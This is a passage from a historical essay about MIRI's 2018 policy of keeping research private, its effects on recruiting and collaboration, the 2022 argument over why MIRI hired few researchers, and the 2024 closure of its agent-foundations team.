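MIRI was also afraid of helping people build more powerful AI, which Soares explained by contrasting interval arithmetic with probability theory. In interval arithmetic, a computer works with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. Given a number between 4 and 9, it reports that the square root lies between 2 and 3. This protects the user from hidden rounding errors but does not make the calculation any faster, so publishing such a method could hardly speed up AI. Probability theory cannot pick out the cats in a set of pictures by itself, but it was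 central to how people discovered the machine-learning methods that can. MIRI wanted to share work like interval arithmetic as widely as possible. However, it did not know whether its own work was of that kind or more like probability theory, and thought that foreseeing what an insight might lead to five or ten years later was very hard.

This fear is in some tension with the argument from haste. If existing methods were about to produce AI as capable as people, there would be no time for MIRI's theories to make it more powerful, and little point in hiding them. Soares recognised this. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how much time was left, and he did not want to rely on a policy that was safe only if very little time remained.

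The last reason was that secrecy would make it easier for researchers to explore ideas. Soares wrote that many of them, including him, flinched away from ideas whose dangers they had not yet thought through. When MIRI held retreats or set aside rooms where everyone knew that nothing would get out, researchers reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more productively. Under the new policy, they could share an idea with colleagues right away and wait to consider its dangers until they wanted to release it more widely.

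The inhibition was probably real. Anna Salamon recalled that MIRI had "tried paranoidly" to make sure that logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it, although the result had no practical engineering in it. But the only evidence that secrecy removed the inhibition is the researchers' own impressions. In 2020 MIRI noticed that small research retreats in general seemed to produce unusually good conversations, and presumed that much of their energy came from being novel and short. The closed retreats may have gone well partly for the same reason.

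### The costs MIRI expected

MIRI listed five ways in which the policy would make its work harder:

- It would find it harder to attract and evaluate new researchers, because it would have fewer chances to try out collaborations and notice which ones worked well for both sides.
- It could no longer speed up other people's research by sharing insights as they arose.
- Visitors, remote scholars and researchers elsewhere would give it less useful feedback.
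- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support.
- Keeping secrets would bring social costs and extra administration.

MIRI expected these drawbacks to be substantial, which is why it had not adopted the policy years earlier. By 2018 it felt less need for outreach than it had before a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, and it was less short of money. It said it would work hard to offset some of the first drawback, was not very worried about the second, and would probably bear the full effect of the other three.

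MIRI tried to offset this mainly by meeting people in person. Candidates could talk to Shlegeris or another staff member, attend an AIRCS workshop, or apply to become a summer fellow or an intern. MIRI also offered to fund, or help find funding for, "deep, good, and truly new ideas in alignment" from people who did not share its agenda. It invited outside researchers with similar interests to get in touch and perhaps join.

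These measures could make up for some of the lost publicity, but they were a far more expensive way to test people than open collaboration. An exchange of ideas on a public website could go on for a year or two at little cost to MIRI, whereas MIRI could offer only a handful of internships each year.

### How outsiders learn from unfinished work

Sam Eisenstat's route into MIRI shows how sharing unfinished research could help the institute train and recruit people. His refutations of Garrabrant's 2015 conjecture gave him practice on a problem whose answer nobody yet knew, let MIRI see how he handled it, and showed anyone who followed the discussion what the research was like. MIRI would have lost all three benefits if Garrabrant had kept the conjecture internal.

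Secrecy matters more because research taste is hard to write down. A student can learn number theory from old textbooks, and an employer can test her on problems with known answers, without either of them needing this year's results. Research taste is harder to practise on old problems, because a newcomer has to learn to decide which problems are worth solving and how to approach them, and somebody has already made those decisions.

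The policy removed some of the evidence MIRI had used to decide whom to let in, because a candidate now had to win MIRI's trust before she could see many of the problems on which she might have shown her ability. Secrecy arguably mattered less for training recruits once they were inside, if MIRI's skill was tacit like the one in Collins's laser study. Nobody in that study succeeded from written sources alone, so anyone who wanted the skill had to deal with people who already had it. If the same was true at MIRI, its unpublished papers would not have taught anyone much, and recruits could still have learned from colleagues.

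The policy also makes it harder to tell whether the skill was tacit. If a reader of MIRI's later papers could not work out how to continue the research, the missing part might have been something nobody could put into words, or something MIRI had decided not to publish.

### Public progress in agent foundations

MIRI kept more of its research private in 2018 than Garrabrant had expected, so his forecasts for that year give some idea of how far the policy reached into agent foundations. MIRI later printed these forecasts beside his scores for the published work. On his scale, 1 means limited progress, 2 weak-to-modest and 3 modest.

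| Topic | Question | Forecast | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | How should an agent choose when others can predict or inspect its reasoning? | 3 | 2 |
| Embedded world-models | How can an agent represent a world larger than itself? | 3 | 1 |
| Robust delegation | How can an agent build a successor and trust it to keep the same goals? | 2 | 1 |
| Subsystem alignment | How can a designer stop parts of a system from working against the whole? | 2 | 2 |
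| Other | Work that cuts across these topics | 2 | 2 |

Garrabrant thought the largest public result in decision theory was a new version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. In earlier work, the players were programs that could read each other's code without penalty, but in the new version, modeling each other lowered their payoffs.

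Embedded world-models received the lowest score partly because of how Garrabrant dated one result. Eisenstat had found a way to assign probabilities to mathematical claims so that nobody could push the probabilities up and down for ever by choosing which proofs to reveal. Garrabrant thought this deserved a 2, but he counted it towards 2017, when Eisenstat produced it, rather than 2018, when MIRI's staff wrote it up.

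MIRI warned against treating the scores as its view of its overall progress or as a good proxy for it, so readers can't tell from them whether the research went badly or the better results stayed private. Some results were also missing simply because nobody had written them up. For example, Eisenstat and Benson-Tilsen had a way of fitting logical induction into standard probability theory, which MIRI was willing to describe in outline but had not yet published in full.

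The most striking case is the tiling problem, which grew out of the Löbian obstacle MIRI had used to introduce mathematicians to its work in 2013. Soares reported in 2018 that he had stumbled across a solution to the original version while working mainly on the newer research. He was not putting much time into papers, and wrote that one on the solution would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually". It was still forthcoming when MIRI reviewed the year in 2019. A newcomer who started with MIRI's best-known problem could therefore have spent at least several months working on something MIRI had already solved.

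MIRI made no public forecasts for 2019 because it could not predict what it would choose to disclose. After the 2016 reviews, Soares had hoped that a record of successes and failures would let people judge MIRI's mathematical intuitions more objectively. Keeping research private made such a record much harder for outsiders to compile.

Yet some of the research stayed open. Besides its main results for 2018, MIRI listed 24 further pieces, 12 of them by interns and research associates rather than research staff, so people outside the core team could evidently still publish work that MIRI noticed. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesianism, and Demski's posts on probability and decision theory followed in 2020. But by then most of the work outside the 2017 programme was private too, and MIRI described what it published as unrepresentative of its research as a whole.

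### Secrecy between colleagues

Secrecy had started to affect work inside MIRI before the announcement. Jessica Taylor, a researcher there from 2015 to 2017, wrote in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021) that MIRI became very secretive as its leaders came to expect human-level AI sooner. Many researchers were working on secret projects, and she learned almost nothing about them. She and others were told not even to ask each other what they were working on, in case somebody would have to reveal that a secret project existed. Instead, they were supposed to tell an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch.

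If this is accurate, it would have hindered apprenticeship more than a ban on publishing would have. Colleagues often discover which details matter only by talking and working together, as Collins's laser builders did, so an executive would have had to guess in advance which conversations would be useful. A new researcher could have sat near experienced colleagues for months without learning how they chose a problem or why they gave one up. Taylor thought she did some of her best research at MIRI, including her part in logical induction and reflective oracles, both collaborations.

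The rule also seems to conflict with the purpose of the 2018 policy, which was to let researchers share ideas freely with each other before worrying about the outside world. MIRI may have relaxed the rule after Taylor left, or applied it only to certain projects.

Taylor's post was mostly about mental-health crises, including her own, in the social circle around MIRI and CFAR, and readers mostly disputed what had caused them. She compared the two organisations with Leverage Research, another Bay Area group, whose former members had described harmful experiences there. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued that she had left out the influence of a different social group, and many readers found his comment more valuable than her post. She replied to him at length in *Occupational Infohazards* (Taylor, 2021).

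Staff disputed parts of Taylor's account but did not clearly dispute the part about research. She added clarifications from Soares and Salamon to her post. Soares clarified a plan for averting catastrophe that Taylor had attributed to MIRI. Salamon clarified how far CFAR expected people to change themselves and what she had meant by a remark about a colleague. Taylor did not change her description of the rule. A former employee of both organisations was confident that the psychological harm at Leverage had been more widespread and different in kind, at least compared with MIRI and CFAR since mid-2017. Another commenter, who had recently talked to many people about Leverage, thought its secrecy had been far more extreme than anything at MIRI or CFAR. In these comparisons, neither commenter addressed whether MIRI's researchers could talk to each other about their work.

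One reader thought keeping secrets within the organisation made no sense, since MIRI's own researchers presumably understood the danger and would not misuse an idea. A defender of the rule could answer that a secret is safer if fewer people know it, but that benefit has to be weighed against what colleagues could have taught each other, and MIRI's team was already small.

### A donor's objection

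Donors, like candidates, had to decide whether to trust MIRI without seeing most of its work. One long-standing supporter stopped giving in 2018 because of the policy, and also because MIRI had a large budget and reserves. This donor had once been a summer fellow at the Singularity Institute and wrote a yearly review of AI safety charities for other donors. A year earlier, the donor had understood that MIRI would do secret research in addition to its existing programmes, and had not expected nearly all of its research to become private.

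The donor accepted that some research might be too dangerous to publish, and that few groups would be much better suited than MIRI to doing it in secret. But an organisation might also publish nothing because it had discovered nothing, or because its staff enjoyed believing they had exciting secrets. The donor saw possible ways to address this problem, such as letting a few large funders inspect the work and vouch for it, but did not know whether MIRI had any such arrangement.

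The reviews also objected that secrecy could hurt recruitment. The donor believed that research fields grow when people solve interesting problems and the prestige of the solutions attracts newcomers. By hiding its best work, MIRI risked making the field look unproductive to people who might have joined it. The 2019 review added that MIRI was probably becoming more isolated. Two academic philosophers had criticised its decision theory that year. The donor thought their objections missed the mark, but the philosophers had shown convincingly that MIRI's researchers misunderstood some of the academic work they were attacking. MIRI replied that *The Journal of Philosophy*, a leading journal, had just accepted one of its papers on the subject. The reply is fair, but it concerns a paper that MIRI had chosen to make public.

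Losing this donor does not seem to have left MIRI short of money. In 2020 it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from others. Because more than two thirds of this money came from Open Philanthropy, MIRI could manage without persuading many small donors, but it had no similar substitute for a wide pool of interested mathematicians.

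In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* (2025), a reader suggested that if some projects were too dangerous to describe, MIRI could at least say how many hours it had spent on them and whether they were still running. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI had adopted the policy of keeping research private because it feared speeding up progress towards superhuman AI, but that this was not why it published no exhaustive list of its outputs. The 2018 announcement gave several other reasons for the policy, including the time it takes to explain research to outsiders.

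### Hiring before and after the policy

MIRI was already hiring slowly between 2014 and 2016, when it had no general policy of keeping research private, so the 2018 policy cannot have caused its original difficulty in finding researchers. At most, it made that difficulty worse.

MIRI's overall hiring sped up after it announced the policy. Of the eight research staff it added in the two years to December 2019, six joined after the announcement. This suggests that many capable people were willing to join an organisation whose main project they could not read about. It does not show that secrecy was harmless, because MIRI was also spending far more, holding frequent workshops and looking mainly for engineers.

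Agent foundations hiring is a better test of whether secrecy put mathematicians off, but it involved too few people to settle much. Garrabrant, Demski, Eisenstat and Benson-Tilsen, who did much of the public work MIRI listed for 2018, had all joined by the end of 2017. If secrecy was a deterrent, few others would be expected to join after that, but the same is true if MIRI was hiring for agent foundations at a much slower pace, as it had said it was. Hiring before and after November 2018 also can't be compared cleanly because, according to Taylor, secrecy was already disrupting collaboration in 2017.

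Any serious damage the policy did to recruitment in agent foundations probably came from 2020 onwards. MIRI had promised to make up for lost collaborations by meeting people in person, but the summer fellows programme apparently ended in 2019 and the pandemic then ruled out in-person internships, while the research stayed private by default. A mathematician who became interested in 2020 could read what Garrabrant, Demski and Kosoy had published, but had few ways left to work with MIRI's researchers on their unpublished work.

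## The 2022 argument over why MIRI did not hire more people

In early 2022, people argued publicly about why MIRI employed so few researchers when it feared that AI would kill everyone and did not urgently need money. The argument began in the comments on Scott Alexander's blog and moved to Less Wrong, where *Have You Tried Hiring People?* (2022) reprinted much of it. Most of the critics knew about MIRI's hiring only from its website, but a former employee who had helped run its recruiting answered them at length.

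The critics argued that if MIRI could not find enough qualified people, it should raise its salaries until it could. Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their donations and careers, reportedly had $46 billion to give away. The post quoted Yudkowsky's own account of how grown-ups get things done: "You use money to employ full-time specialists."

A commenter, Melvin, found two job notices on MIRI's careers page, along with the statement "we're doing less hiring than in recent years". An employee had updated the page in 2021, after the complaint in *Is MIRI actually hiring and does Buck Shlegeris still work*, to explain that the pandemic and a strategy review were slowing hiring. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose writing from the 2019 summer programme MIRI had highlighted, replied to Melvin that MIRI had a massive pile of funding and was desperate for more useful research.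 But MIRI was not trying to expand the agent-foundations team at the time, so the careers page described that team's hiring more accurately than Kokotajlo did.

The critics' estimates of MIRI's wealth also differed widely. One thought it had about $10 billion. Another, going by its tax filings and donations page, estimated about $10 million, which would have lasted some 16 months at MIRI's 2020 rate of spending. That sum was enough to pay a few people very well, but MIRI would have needed new donations to outbid technology companies for a whole team.

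### The recommended path to a research fellowship

MIRI's research fellows were permanent, full-time researchers. The job notice had a section on the "recommended path" to becoming one, and a critic who tried to follow it had trouble with each step.

| Step | What an applicant found in early 2022 |
|---|---|
| Attend at least one MIRI research workshop before applying | The last workshop listed was in 2018, and there was no date for another |
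| Go to several meetings of the nearest MIRIx group | The UK had two groups, and many countries had none |
| Publish new and interesting ideas on the research forum | The AI Alignment Forum accepted very few new members and advised newcomers to post on Less Wrong first |

MIRI (2014) had already told mathematicians who wanted a job to apply for a workshop next, rather than for the position. MIRI's research guide later described two usual ways to join the team. Candidates could get to know MIRI's researchers at a workshop, or they could solve an open problem from its forum and post the solution, which is close to what Eisenstat did. These instructions were reasonable when MIRI held several workshops a year and discussed unfinished work in public. By 2022 it did less of both, but the notice still asked for a workshop. A later version of MIRI's *Get Involved With Our Research* drops the workshops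 and directs people with a strong technical background to the Alignment Forum and Less Wrong.

Some readers thought the notice looked like a scam or "instructions for joining a cult". One asked whether candidates had to pay to attend the workshops, and could not find out. (MIRI had paid all expenses at AIRCS.) Others called the cult comparison absurd, since ordinary employers expect a degree that takes years and a lot of money. One critic replied that a computer science degree qualifies people to work for many companies, while a good record on the Alignment Forum mainly qualified them to work for MIRI. Someone who spent six months on the path and failed would have little to show another employer.

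Defenders also suggested that the hurdles might keep out bad candidates without deterring good ones. The hurdles would certainly have kept out people with little interest in AI risk, but they also favoured people with free time, savings and a home near a MIRIx group, none of which has much to do with mathematical ability. The critic who mapped the groups worked out that Terence Tao, a Fields medalist in Los Angeles, would have had to drive six hours to the nearest one.

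Two people in the discussion had already taken some steps toward a job at MIRI. A software engineer had published technical posts on the Alignment Forum about a problem MIRI had said it was interested in. The engineer waited months for a response from MIRI and got a single dismissive sentence, but found an ordinary programming job in less than a month. A former summer fellow would "definitely" have applied for a permanent version of the summer programme, and was doing a PhD instead because there were no prominent advertisements for alignment research. MIRI may have had good reasons to turn down either of them, but the fellow had already had the kind of contact the notice asked for and apparently did not know there was a job to apply for.

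### The former recruiter's explanation

The former employee started at MIRI in 2016 and was one of three people more or less responsible for recruiting. Shlegeris, the main recruiter, dealt with engineers, while the former employee handled agent-foundations candidates until Ó Riain took over. The former employee accepted that MIRI's investment in hiring had been half-hearted, and he ranked the causes.

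The first reason he gave was weak management. MIRI had little capacity to manage people, so it wanted recruits who could work out for themselves what would reduce existential risk. He imagined that if MIRI paid $1 million a year, someone who joined for the money might try to make it good at extracting money from its funders rather than at preventing a catastrophe. He wrote that another organisation might have known how to use mercenaries, "but that org was not MIRI".

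His second reason was that MIRI had no great recruiters, and so never reached the point where good hires brought in more good hires. He gave the example of Tanya Singh, who emailed MIRI after reading *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI. Her email sat among the uncertain cases until he noticed it and thought she looked exciting. A colleague provided a contact at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and she got a job there. He had also heard that someone who knew the field well once found valuable messages buried in Yudkowsky's inbox, and he thought that person's knowledge mattered.

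One critic had proposed that MIRI pay a search firm $50,000 to $100,000 per hire. If the former employee was right about the inboxes, such a firm would at first have missed some of the best candidates. But an insider could have taught a recruiter what to look for, and promising people were already writing to MIRI when nobody there had time to assess them.

The former employee considered Shlegeris MIRI's best recruiter because he was extroverted, thought well about AI safety and could judge technical skill in an interview. Shlegeris was also good at research, so he did not recruit full-time, and MIRI may have lost candidates because of slow replies. The former employee estimated that Shlegeris spent about a year recruiting, and that the people MIRI hired as a result did about as much work as Shlegeris would have done in that year. He was therefore unsure whether Shlegeris should have spent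 more time recruiting.

That estimate suggests recruiting was barely worthwhile, but the result depends on who did the recruiting. If MIRI had paid a recruiter who did no research, it would have lost little research time. The gain from recruiting may also have been small because MIRI turned away from the engineering programme soon after many of the engineers arrived.

The third reason was money, because MIRI's funding had arrived late. In 2016 MIRI asked new staff how much they needed for money not to be an issue, and then decided whether to pay it. The former employee gave two figures. The lower one would have left him $1,000 a month after expenses. The higher one was three times as much and would have matched his income as a data scientist in Texas, adjusted for the cost of living near San Francisco. He hinted that MIRI preferred the lower one. He thought that when MIRI began hiring engineers,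 in about 2018, it paid them $100,000 to $200,000 a year, probably around 60 per cent of what they could have earned at Facebook. Another commenter claimed that MIRI had paid Kmett $400,000 a year, so it may have made exceptions for people it particularly wanted.

These figures fit Soares's 2018 statement that MIRI could pay people enough, if "enough" meant enough to live on comfortably. They also mean that an engineer gave up a large part of her income to join. This would have put off people who did not share MIRI's fears, but given the former employee's first reason, MIRI may not have minded.

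This is one person's recollection, and he no longer spoke for MIRI or had access to the emails he described. The most precise figures are about engineers, whom he did not recruit himself, and he gave none for agent foundations. On the other hand, he had been one of MIRI's recruiters, and he still blamed its recruiting.

### A job that needed no new theorems

The former employee also tried to fill a post called the Machine Learning Living Library. In *ML Living Library Opening*, MIRI asked for "a very specialized autodidact" who would read every interesting-looking paper on machine learning and keep the researchers informed. MIRI gave at least two people a trial, hired nobody, and stopped taking applications in January 2021.

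According to the former employee, MIRI was in effect offering to pay someone to learn skills that would earn them far more elsewhere. He had to judge both whether a candidate could learn the subject and whether she would then leave, and he could not find a way to judge both. A critic of MIRI's hiring in general pointed out that most employers who train their staff accept some risk that they will leave. MIRI could have offered a salary closer to what the person would be worth once trained.

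The vacancy is useful evidence because the work required someone who could judge which of many new papers mattered, but not someone who could invent mathematics or who had MIRI's taste in theorems. Many people outside MIRI already had that judgement about machine learning, so MIRI did not need to teach it in person. In this case at least, the former employee's difficulty was with retention and assessment rather than with teaching a tacit skill.

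### Applicants who waited for an answer

Viktoriya, a programmer who had applied to MIRI from Russia in February 2020, asked the question about the $46 billion that opens the Less Wrong post. She was also the frustrated applicant a board member replied to in 2021. In June 2022 she published a fuller account, *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here’s what happened next*.

The company that ran MIRI's entrance quiz told her she had done particularly well. The same day, Shlegeris rejected her but sent a list of tasks that might change his mind, each of which looked like it would take about a week. She completed eight chapters of exercises in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Shlegeris was impressed and promised to get back to her about next steps. Two months later he wrote that the pandemic had disrupted hiring and that MIRI would contact her when hiring resumed,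 but it never did. When she applied again in 2021, she got an automatic reply directing her to the quiz again.

Viktoriya suspected that MIRI had stopped needing programmers by the end of February 2020 and used the pandemic as an excuse, and she pointed out that it had hired at least three other people since. The board member had said that those three filled niche posts assisting particular people, but the strategy review probably did matter as well as the pandemic. The board member also admitted that MIRI had not known how to update its job notices and had been procrastinating. MIRI need not have acted in bad faith, but it left a candidate who had passed its test uncertain for more than a year.

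A former employee who had handled one of the inboxes, apparently the same one who took part in the earlier argument, explained how this could happen. MIRI tracked its applicants, but it had no targets for how quickly or how often to reply, and nobody checked whether it had forgotten people. He found it easy to reject someone politely but hard to decide whether to, because many people were borderline, or might be useful only if MIRI later chose to expand in their direction. Some of them waited a long time and others never heard back. He thought he would now tell such people that they were on a waiting list, with about a 10 per cent chance of hearing more within three months.

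Several readers pointed out that large technology companies also leave applicants waiting. Those companies can lose a few good applicants without much harm, but MIRI had added only about four researchers a year at its fastest.

### Whether higher pay would have found researchers

Several commenters disagreed, because they thought few people could do MIRI's research, whatever the salary. Kokotajlo argued that money buys results cheaply only when they are easy to measure. Somebody at MIRI would have to read a new theorist's work closely to judge whether it was good. He also guessed, loosely, that the best people are 100 times as productive as those at the 95th percentile, who are themselves ten times as productive as those at the 90th, and that people at about the 70th are worse than useless. If so, ten people at the 95th percentile would produce a tenth as much as one of the best, and would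 give senior staff far more to read.

Kokotajlo asked why, if money could attract researchers, nobody indifferent to AI risk had ever sent MIRI a proof extending logical induction and demanded a job. Melvin answered that he had never heard of MIRI having well-paid research jobs. Another reader was astonished to learn that anyone was offering six figures, and said he might have signed up. The lack of such applicants would be good evidence that money didn't work only if many mathematicians had known about the offer.

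Critics wanted a bolder test, such as paying Terence Tao $500,000 to spend half of each year on alignment. Yudkowsky replied that MIRI would "absolutely pay him" if he came to them wanting to work on the problem. But he said his advisers always told him that people at that level won't work on problems that don't interest them, and that MIRI had "extensively verified" that offering money did not work particularly well on university professors. Another commenter knew of offers above $500,000 a year to leading academics, mostly in machine learning and computer science, who often refused. The commenter said there had been few such offers, and that some recipients reacted badly, as if they were being bribed.

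This is reasonable evidence that MIRI could not recruit famous professors with money alone. It has less bearing on the people MIRI did hire, who were mostly young with few publications, and to whom a secure, well-paid post might have mattered more. It also concerns what people want to work on, so it doesn't rule out that many of them could have done the research.

Another argument that suitable people were scarce was that the job required several qualities at once. One commenter listed intelligence, sound judgement, motivation and the capacity for new ideas, and thought that plenty of people had the first but lacked one of the others. If each of the other three occurred independently in one intelligent person in ten, only one in a thousand would have them all. However, motivation can change, and good recruiters spend much of their time trying to increase it.

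The same commenter believed that MIRI had tried training students on a small scale for six months to two years, and that few of them became researchers who could make progress without more help than was worth giving. A record of such a trial would be the most important evidence in the argument. But the internships and study grants in MIRI's published reviews lasted six months at most, and MIRI wanted to hire a third of its 2018 interns, which does not suggest that training was hopeless.

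Chris Leong, an outsider, had drawn a similar defence with his list of barriers to entry, *Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research* (2022). A commenter who was working on ways to train theorists replied that MIRI had tried internships and workshops and "the yields just weren't that great". The commenter argued that the field had no agreed methods or standards, so nobody knew which skills to teach. Newcomers had to find their own way because that was the job itself, and an easier route in would select the wrong people. This is a good reason not to copy a university syllabus, but it doesn't do much to justify leaving emails unanswered or asking people to attend workshops that no longer took place.

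### Self-direction, skill and supervision

The former employee and those who argued that suitable researchers were scarce agreed that MIRI needed self-directed people, but they meant somewhat different things. The former employee's example of the million-dollar recruit is about loyalty, since such a person might understand what would help and still prefer to do something else. Loyalty to a cause is not a skill, tacit or otherwise, and wanting it in recruits fits the explanation that MIRI required agreement with its worldview.

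A loyal recruit still has to know what work is worth doing, but she doesn't need to know it on her first day if somebody else can tell her. Somebody in the engineering programme probably could have told new engineers what to work on, and Shlegeris himself had thought that MIRI might have been able to hire more people if it had had more management capacity. So MIRI seems to have needed self-directed engineers largely because it failed to supervise them.

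Agent foundations is harder to classify. Choosing the problem was much of the work, and in 2013 Yudkowsky had found it extremely difficult to isolate problems he could hand to other people. A professional manager could have answered emails and arranged meetings, but only a researcher with taste could have told a mathematician which theorem to try next, and doing so took time from that researcher's own work. A shortage of supervisors could therefore have arisen because few people had this tacit skill. It could equally have arisen because those few preferred research to teaching, and the former employee did not say which. He never claimed that candidates had worked beside MIRI's theorists and failed to learn, though nobody had asked him about that.

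MIRI has since recruited more conventionally for other kinds of work. Brewer and Barnett (2025), in *Announcing*, offered fellows on its technical governance team $1,200 a week for eight weeks, the first of which was for choosing a well-defined project. *MIRI Comms is hiring*, from late 2025, described plans for a recruiting push on LinkedIn, much as the critics had suggested, to find two to eight communications staff within three months. It is easier to define a project or judge a candidate in these fields than in agent foundations. MIRI may also have become better at hiring.

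One commenter who replied to Leong, an enthusiast for agent foundations, had urged people at MIRI to set up something like a PhD apprenticeship and had met with little interest. The commenter guessed that MIRI wanted only a few people with proven records, thought that teaching would take too much time, or lacked the organisational energy. This account is second-hand, and the people at MIRI may have had other reasons. But if MIRI thought its skill could spread only through close contact, it had good reason to take up the idea, unless it doubted that most people could learn the skill at all or could not spare anyone to teach it.

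## The team that was not expanded and then closed, 2021 to 2024

In a footnote to its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI wrote that its agent-foundations team had stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, and that it "didn't put any effort into trying to expand the team". Critics began asking in those years why MIRI employed so few researchers. Because MIRI wasn't trying to expand the agent-foundations team, its hiring figures from this period are very little evidence of how many people would have joined or how well they would have done.

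MIRI stopped looking while it was trying to find a new strategy, having given up on the private programme it began in 2017. It might have stopped because its earlier searches had gone badly, but it did not give this reason. In a status report from late 2024, MIRI (2024) said it began cutting its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021. Its spending peaked in 2020, when it had the most staff, and reached a low in 2022. The agent-foundations team stayed the same size throughout 2021 and 2022, so any staff cuts in those years were made elsewhere in the organisation.

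MIRI still met people who wanted to work on AI safety. It helped set up a shared office for other organisations, including Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. It often advised researchers and engineers to apply to Redwood if they didn't obviously fit "the far more unusual and constrained research niches at MIRI". It did not say how many people it referred, or whether any of them might have suited agent foundations with training.

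### Why MIRI turned to policy

In 2023 MIRI began to put policy and public communications ahead of research. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until humanity understood the subject far better.

MIRI thought that without such a halt, research would have too little time to succeed. OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of MIRI's staff had expected. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median forecast was that artificial general intelligence would arrive in nine years. The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one researcher expected it to take 52.

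Nine years is long enough to train a newcomer. Soares went from studying textbooks to writing a technical report for MIRI within a year, and Hubinger began his best-known paper around the time of a summer internship. MIRI's pessimism therefore seems to have been more about how much research remained than about how long it takes to train a researcher. It wrote that the field had made little progress compared with what was needed, "including at MIRI", and that most other groups worked on problems that avoided the central difficulties.

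Meanwhile the public had been more receptive than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* calling for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the magazine's most-read page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a US Senate forum by asking everyone present how likely they thought a catastrophe was. MIRI still considered policy work very unlikely to succeed, but thought it was better than any other plan it knew of.

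MIRI did not list a shortage of researchers among its reasons, but a shortage could still have contributed, since a field with few people will probably move slowly. One reader of the update guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. The reader compared them to late nineteenth-century physicists, who spent decades searching for the ether because they were committed to the idea of absolute rest. More people with different starting points might make sudden progress, as Einstein did.

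If the reader was right, MIRI's preference for recruits with research taste close to its own did harm beyond keeping the team small, because it favoured people likely to share MIRI's mistakes. But Einstein is one of the great successes of science, and the people whose unusual approach led nowhere are much harder to count.

Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, recorded her disagreement with the new strategy in the update itself. She accepted that MIRI could help with policy in the short term, but thought research was its greater strength in the medium to long term. She expected to achieve more by persuading scientists and decision-makers at AI companies than by hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. She was only partly defending agent foundations, since she wanted more staff for empirical work and wanted MIRI to use what it had learned from agent foundations to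 develop theory that could support safety standards. She founded and led MIRI's technical governance team and later left the institute to work on the security of AI data centres, according to *Lisa Thiergart*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

### Enhancing human intelligence first

Soares and Yudkowsky were more pessimistic about research. They believed humanity should first enhance its own intelligence, for example by uploading (running a person's mind on a computer), and leave alignment to the smarter people this produced.

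On this view, the obstacle was ability rather than tacit skill. In Collins's laser study, some laboratories already had the know-how, and others could get it by visiting them. Soares and Yudkowsky did not think anyone had the equivalent for alignment. They thought the task was beyond present-day people, presumably including themselves, and an apprentice can learn only what the master knows. If they had thought the obstacle was a skill that passes slowly from person to person, they could have proposed using a long halt in AI development to train many more researchers.

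Their view does less to explain why MIRI hired so few people in earlier years. Solving alignment is much harder than contributing to agent foundations, and Garrabrant and his colleagues proved interesting theorems about logical induction without any enhancement. Soares and Yudkowsky may also have been generalising from disappointing results that had other causes, such as secrecy or a poor choice of problems. Others at MIRI had different levels of hope.

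Soares also favoured enhancement for a reason that did not depend on how talented researchers were. Regulators might struggle to tell when it had become safe to resume work on AI. Enhancing people carries much lower risks, and it is clearer what would count as success.

### The closure in June 2024

In January 2024 MIRI still planned to continue its alignment research and expand its research team. On 14 June, MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that the agent-foundations team would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and were what MIRI called its sponsors. As AI advanced, they had increasingly doubted that this kind of work would produce significant results in time, and had moved on to other priorities.

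Open Philanthropy's advisers had raised a similar doubt about timing in 2016, when Soares was more hopeful than they were about what basic research could change. By 2024 the people who had started the team had doubts too, so MIRI had little reason to recruit for it, regardless of how many good candidates there were.

MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, which would have let it operate under MIRI's legal status with money set aside for it. They decided against both. MIRI praised the team's "stellar work" but named only Garrabrant and did not say how many people were leaving.

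One reader asked why an organisation that wanted to pause AI would drop research that the pause was supposed to make time for. A MIRI employee replied that the institute still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more. Its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though the employee thought the work did more good than harm.

Another person had drafted an open letter against the closure but changed their mind after talking to the team. They now thought the researchers would be better off in an organisation devoted to their work, where the team could raise its own money and set its own agenda. They were trying to help create one, but reported that the researchers had not yet settled on a leadership structure or a research agenda. This may have been only confusion after a sudden change, and a second commenter thought the team did not need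 a shared agenda yet. But a team without a clear leader would probably struggle to recruit and supervise newcomers, whoever employed it.

Abram Demski, another member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), posted on 8 August, that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he had been out of work for a little over a month. The discussions that led to the closure had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. He then had to look for grants and jobs, and set up a page where people could pay for his work directly. MIRI's *September 2024 Newsletter* (2024) linked to his post.

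Demski planned to continue working on tiling agents, where he thought the central difficulty was trust. An agent cannot predict in detail what something more intelligent than itself will do, so it has to rely on general principles, such as an understanding of the other's goals. People at MIRI and outside it had advised him to keep doing roughly what he had been doing.

Demski also thought that secrecy slowed research significantly, because private work lacks the feedback that public work gets, although some people at MIRI disagreed. He felt somewhat burned out by highly secretive work. People at MIRI had always assumed that "something would happen" if they came up with a good enough result, he wrote, but he had never been clear what. This is one person's impression, but Demski had worked there for about seven years. It suggests that secrecy made existing researchers less productive, which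 could have held the programme back even if it deterred no recruits.

According to his *Understanding Trust project update*, Demski carried on independently and mentored four people in spring 2025. Two of them became coauthors of a paper he had drafted in 2024.

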